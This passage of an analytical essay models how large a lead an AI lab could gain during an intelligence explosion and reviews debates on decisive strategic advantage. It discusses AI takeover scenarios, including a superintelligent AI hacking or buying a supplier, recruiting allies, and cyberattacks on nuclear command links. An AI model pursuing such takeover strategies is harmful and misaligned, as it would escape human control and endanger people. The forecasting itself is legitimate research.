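| Slowing, r = 0.8 | 1 (2 times) | 0.5 (1.4 times) | 0.4 (1.3 times) |

The compute-bound case gives the largest lead for the first five years. The accelerating case overtakes it about four months after that, and its lead then grows very quickly.

The time lead is six months throughout the table, because the follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay. For the r = 1.2 case, the equation gives

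capability lead in doublings = 10 × log₂(1 + time lead / time left)

where "time left" is the time until the equation reaches infinite efficiency, and 10 is 1/(λ−β). With 30 months left, a six-month lead is worth 2.7 doublings. With six months left, it is worth ten.

The formula quantifies Bostrom's comparison between the length of the transition and the usual gap between competitors. The gaps he found for past strategic technologies ranged from one month to five years. With 30 months left, a one-month gap corresponds to half a doubling and a five-year gap to 16 doublings.

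The seven-year figure is hard to believe. By then the leader has doubled its efficiency 40 times, a trillionfold gain, and each further doubling takes about 11 days. No lab could keep that up if it still needed three months to train a model.

A large lead could come sooner if automation brought both an immediate jump in the pace of research and further acceleration. If the pace triples at the start, r is 1.2, and the follower still starts six months late, the leader is ten doublings ahead after two years.

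### Changing one assumption at a time

If the follower can copy the leader, then every three months it closes half the gap between what it knows and what the leader knew three months earlier. Its delay shrinks from six months towards three, which roughly halves the capability lead in every case.

The leader could instead have twice the follower's research compute. If AI does all the research, the leader can run twice as many AI researchers, which makes its progress 1.52 times as fast when λ is 0.6. The effect is smaller in the compute-bound case, provided that both labs' compute keeps growing fast enough to maintain their pace. The leader is then roughly where the follower will be once the follower's compute has doubled, which adds about one doubling of efficiency if r is about 1.

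The final assumption is that progress has a ceiling 36 doublings above the starting point, near the middle of Forethought's range, and that r falls evenly to zero on the way there. In the compute-bound case, the assumption is only that progress stops at the ceiling.

The table shows the lead after four years, in doublings. Five years would be too late to compare every case, because with twice the compute and an r of 1.2, the leader's efficiency becomes infinite just before then.

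| Change | Compute-bound | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Follower copies | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Leader has twice the research compute | About 4 | 15 | 2.7 |
| Both labs face a ceiling | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Extra compute makes the most difference over four years because it lengthens the time lead. When AI does all the research, the follower ends up 31 months behind instead of six, whatever the value of r. If r is 1.2, the leader also reaches the very fast stage of the acceleration long before its rival. If r is 0.8, the lead grows towards a limit of four doublings, whereas it would shrink between equal labs.

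Copying can undo most of that advantage. If the leader has twice the compute, a follower that copies by the same rule cuts the lead after four years from 15 doublings to 4.4 at r = 1.2, and from 2.7 to 0.5 at r = 0.8. A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so it gains more each time it copies.

Over seven years, the ceiling matters most in the accelerating case. The lead between equal labs peaks at 1.3 doublings and falls to 0.7 by the seventh year, instead of reaching 10.5 as it would without a ceiling. Moving the ceiling to 53 doublings, the top of Forethought's range, raises the peak only to 1.4. The ceiling limits the lead long before either lab gets near it, because r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to it. This assumes that r falls evenly. If r stayed at 1.2 until just below the ceiling, the lead could grow much larger before it collapsed.

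A ceiling removes the advantage of extra compute more slowly. At r = 1.2, a leader with twice the compute is still 5.7 doublings ahead after four years if the ceiling is 36 doublings away.

The copying rule's own weak point is its fixed delay of three months. At r = 1.2 without a ceiling, that delay gives the leader a lead of 6.2 doublings by the seventh year. If copying sped up in step with research, the lead would stay at half a doubling.

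### Would copying speed up too?

Much of the published argument about decisive leads depends on how quickly a leader's advances reach its rivals. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) expected leaks and spying to stay near their present pace, because people and their institutions would not speed up. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

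He imagined a leader that starts a year ahead and is six months ahead by the middle of the transition. He compared that to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years. The lower half of that range falls short of the thirty years Kokotajlo thought would be enough to conquer the world.

He found a more serious flaw himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a whole field finds ten ideas a month and the leader is keeping 30 secret. A rival needs about three months to find that many. If the field speeds up tenfold, the rival needs only nine days, so the leader must have 300 secret ideas to stay three months ahead.

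Kokotajlo compared two labs that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind, as in the r = 1.2 case. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time lead shrinks sharply. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

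That conclusion applies to a leader that contributes a small part of the field's progress. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years might still gain a decisive advantage. Rivals also benefit less from the field's progress when leading labs keep more of their discoveries to themselves.

The argument resumed in August 2025 on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a Forethought essay about whole economies. One commenter, evidently Kokotajlo because he cites the 2019 essay as his own, argued that if AI made a country's progress 100 times as fast, foreign engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take its products apart and copy them. The Forethought essay's author replied that copying is easier than inventing because the copier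 starts with clues, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing.

They then realised they had been imagining different rivals. Copying might well be almost 100 times as fast if both sides had equally good AI. A rival with only human engineers would hardly speed up, and one whose AI was six months behind would be somewhere in between. For the same reason, the fixed copying delay in the worked example is too long for a follower with nearly equal AI, but may be about right for one whose AI is far worse.

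The essay estimates that in the scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo helped to write, a six-month lead could amount to about six orders of magnitude of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). That is about 20 doublings, or one every nine days. The scenario is faster than most forecasts. Forethought's rough calculation from its own simulation gave a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's median case.

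Even after such a gap, the author expected followers to get almost equally good AI once software progress slowed, as in the examples with a ceiling. Kokotajlo replied that the leader would already be building factories and robots by then, and could own more than half of the economy that mattered for further growth. So a temporary software lead could become permanent if the leader turned it into physical capital quickly enough.

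Kokotajlo's own example shows how important compute is. He imagined Israel six months ahead in an intelligence explosion with 5 per cent of the world's compute, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He immediately conceded that the US would catch up quickly, and changed the example to suppose that the US still needed six months to build superintelligence.

### Trade and the rest of the world

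Hanson doubts that one project could get far ahead, because he thinks progress needs more separate improvements than a small project can make. A lab that shuts itself off to keep its discoveries private also gives up the income that would pay for the next ones.

Christiano made a similar argument about trade. Companies let others use their technology because the payments fund more research, so a company that keeps its technology to itself should fall behind those that sell. Kokotajlo answered that investors can support a company without profits for years. In 2019 he gave the example of DeepMind, whose parent company was covering losses of about a billion dollars a year.

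The argument from trade is weaker now that labs sell access to their models while keeping their methods secret. A leader can earn money to buy more chips without publishing its algorithms, although rivals can still distil its models. More chips were the most valuable advantage in the four-year comparison.

The essay itself, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asks what happens if economies grow faster as they get larger. It uses the equation

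Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40. When the larger has quadrupled to 240, the smaller has only doubled to 80, and the larger one's share has risen from 60 to 75 per cent. As with the two cars, the smaller economy follows the same path after a fixed delay.

Trade changes the result because countries that trade grow as one economy. A country with a quarter of the world's output can't outgrow the rest if the rest trade with one another, so it must start with more than half. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and suggests that a similar rise could take the US from about 25 to 70 per cent.

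Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. The country would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales abroad. Those companies would also want to combine their AI with foreign workers and factories, so most of the new machines might be built in other countries. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

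A single company would be better coordinated than a country, but it would start with far less capital. Forethought imagines a lab with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the world in nine months, the lab would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought expected such capital to double about once a year at first, which would give the lab only $1.7 trillion. It later judged faster doubling more plausible if a software explosion came first, but still thought one company was unlikely to outgrow the world.

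Suppliers could make this harder still. In the LessWrong discussion, the essay's author suggested that ASML could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and work with the second lab instead. Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligent AI could get round ASML, for example by hacking it, buying it or paying its suppliers to switch sides.

### What a lead in doublings leaves out

Comparing a lead in doublings with the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 helps show what it could mean for capabilities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that GPT-4 had 100,000 to a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, or 17 to 20 doublings. GPT-2 was barely coherent, while GPT-4 could answer questions fluently. The lead of 2.7 doublings after five years is about a seventh of that compute gap, and the lead of 10.5 after seven years is more than half.

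A lab can also use the same number of doublings in different ways. Forethought cites Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold gain might give a lab 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A lab that used its gains only to run more copies would have more researchers, each no more capable than before.

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, started from an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive (13 doublings) to outcompete the rest of the world. A lab that spent $50 billion a year, as OpenAI plans to do on compute alone, would have to become only about 200 times as productive (eight doublings) if the world economy had not grown since. But making its algorithms 200 times as efficient would not let the lab produce 200 times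 as many goods.

Christiano thought that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to seize theirs. He agreed that a very fast change could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world. He later told Kokotajlo that a major world power could plausibly pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, though he didn't extend this to companies. Kokotajlo answered in his review that a company might instead gain control of a government through lobbying and activism.

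Smaller advantages have sometimes been enough. Participants in Grace's discussion cited the few hundred Spaniards who defeated the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies contributed much to those victories, so better weapons explain them only in part. Kokotajlo thought the example still held because an AI could recruit allies too.

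Whether a lead is enough for a takeover also depends on the world outside the lab. Greenblatt and Mallen call an AI takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25 per cent chance of taking over when nobody else had powerful AI. They note that the same model might or might not meet this definition, depending on how much inference compute it had and how vulnerable the world was. The definition leaves out rivals' AI, so even a takeover-capable system might fail against a follower only a few months behind.

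Even a country far ahead in AI may be unable to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons. Destroying 95 per cent of a rival's 1,000 warheads would still leave 50. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising a podcast interview on the subject, reports that a cyberattack on the networks connecting leaders to their weapons may be more plausible than a strike on bunkers 700 metres underground. But the attacker couldn't test the cyberattack on the real target, so even with much better AI it could hardly be sure the attack would work.
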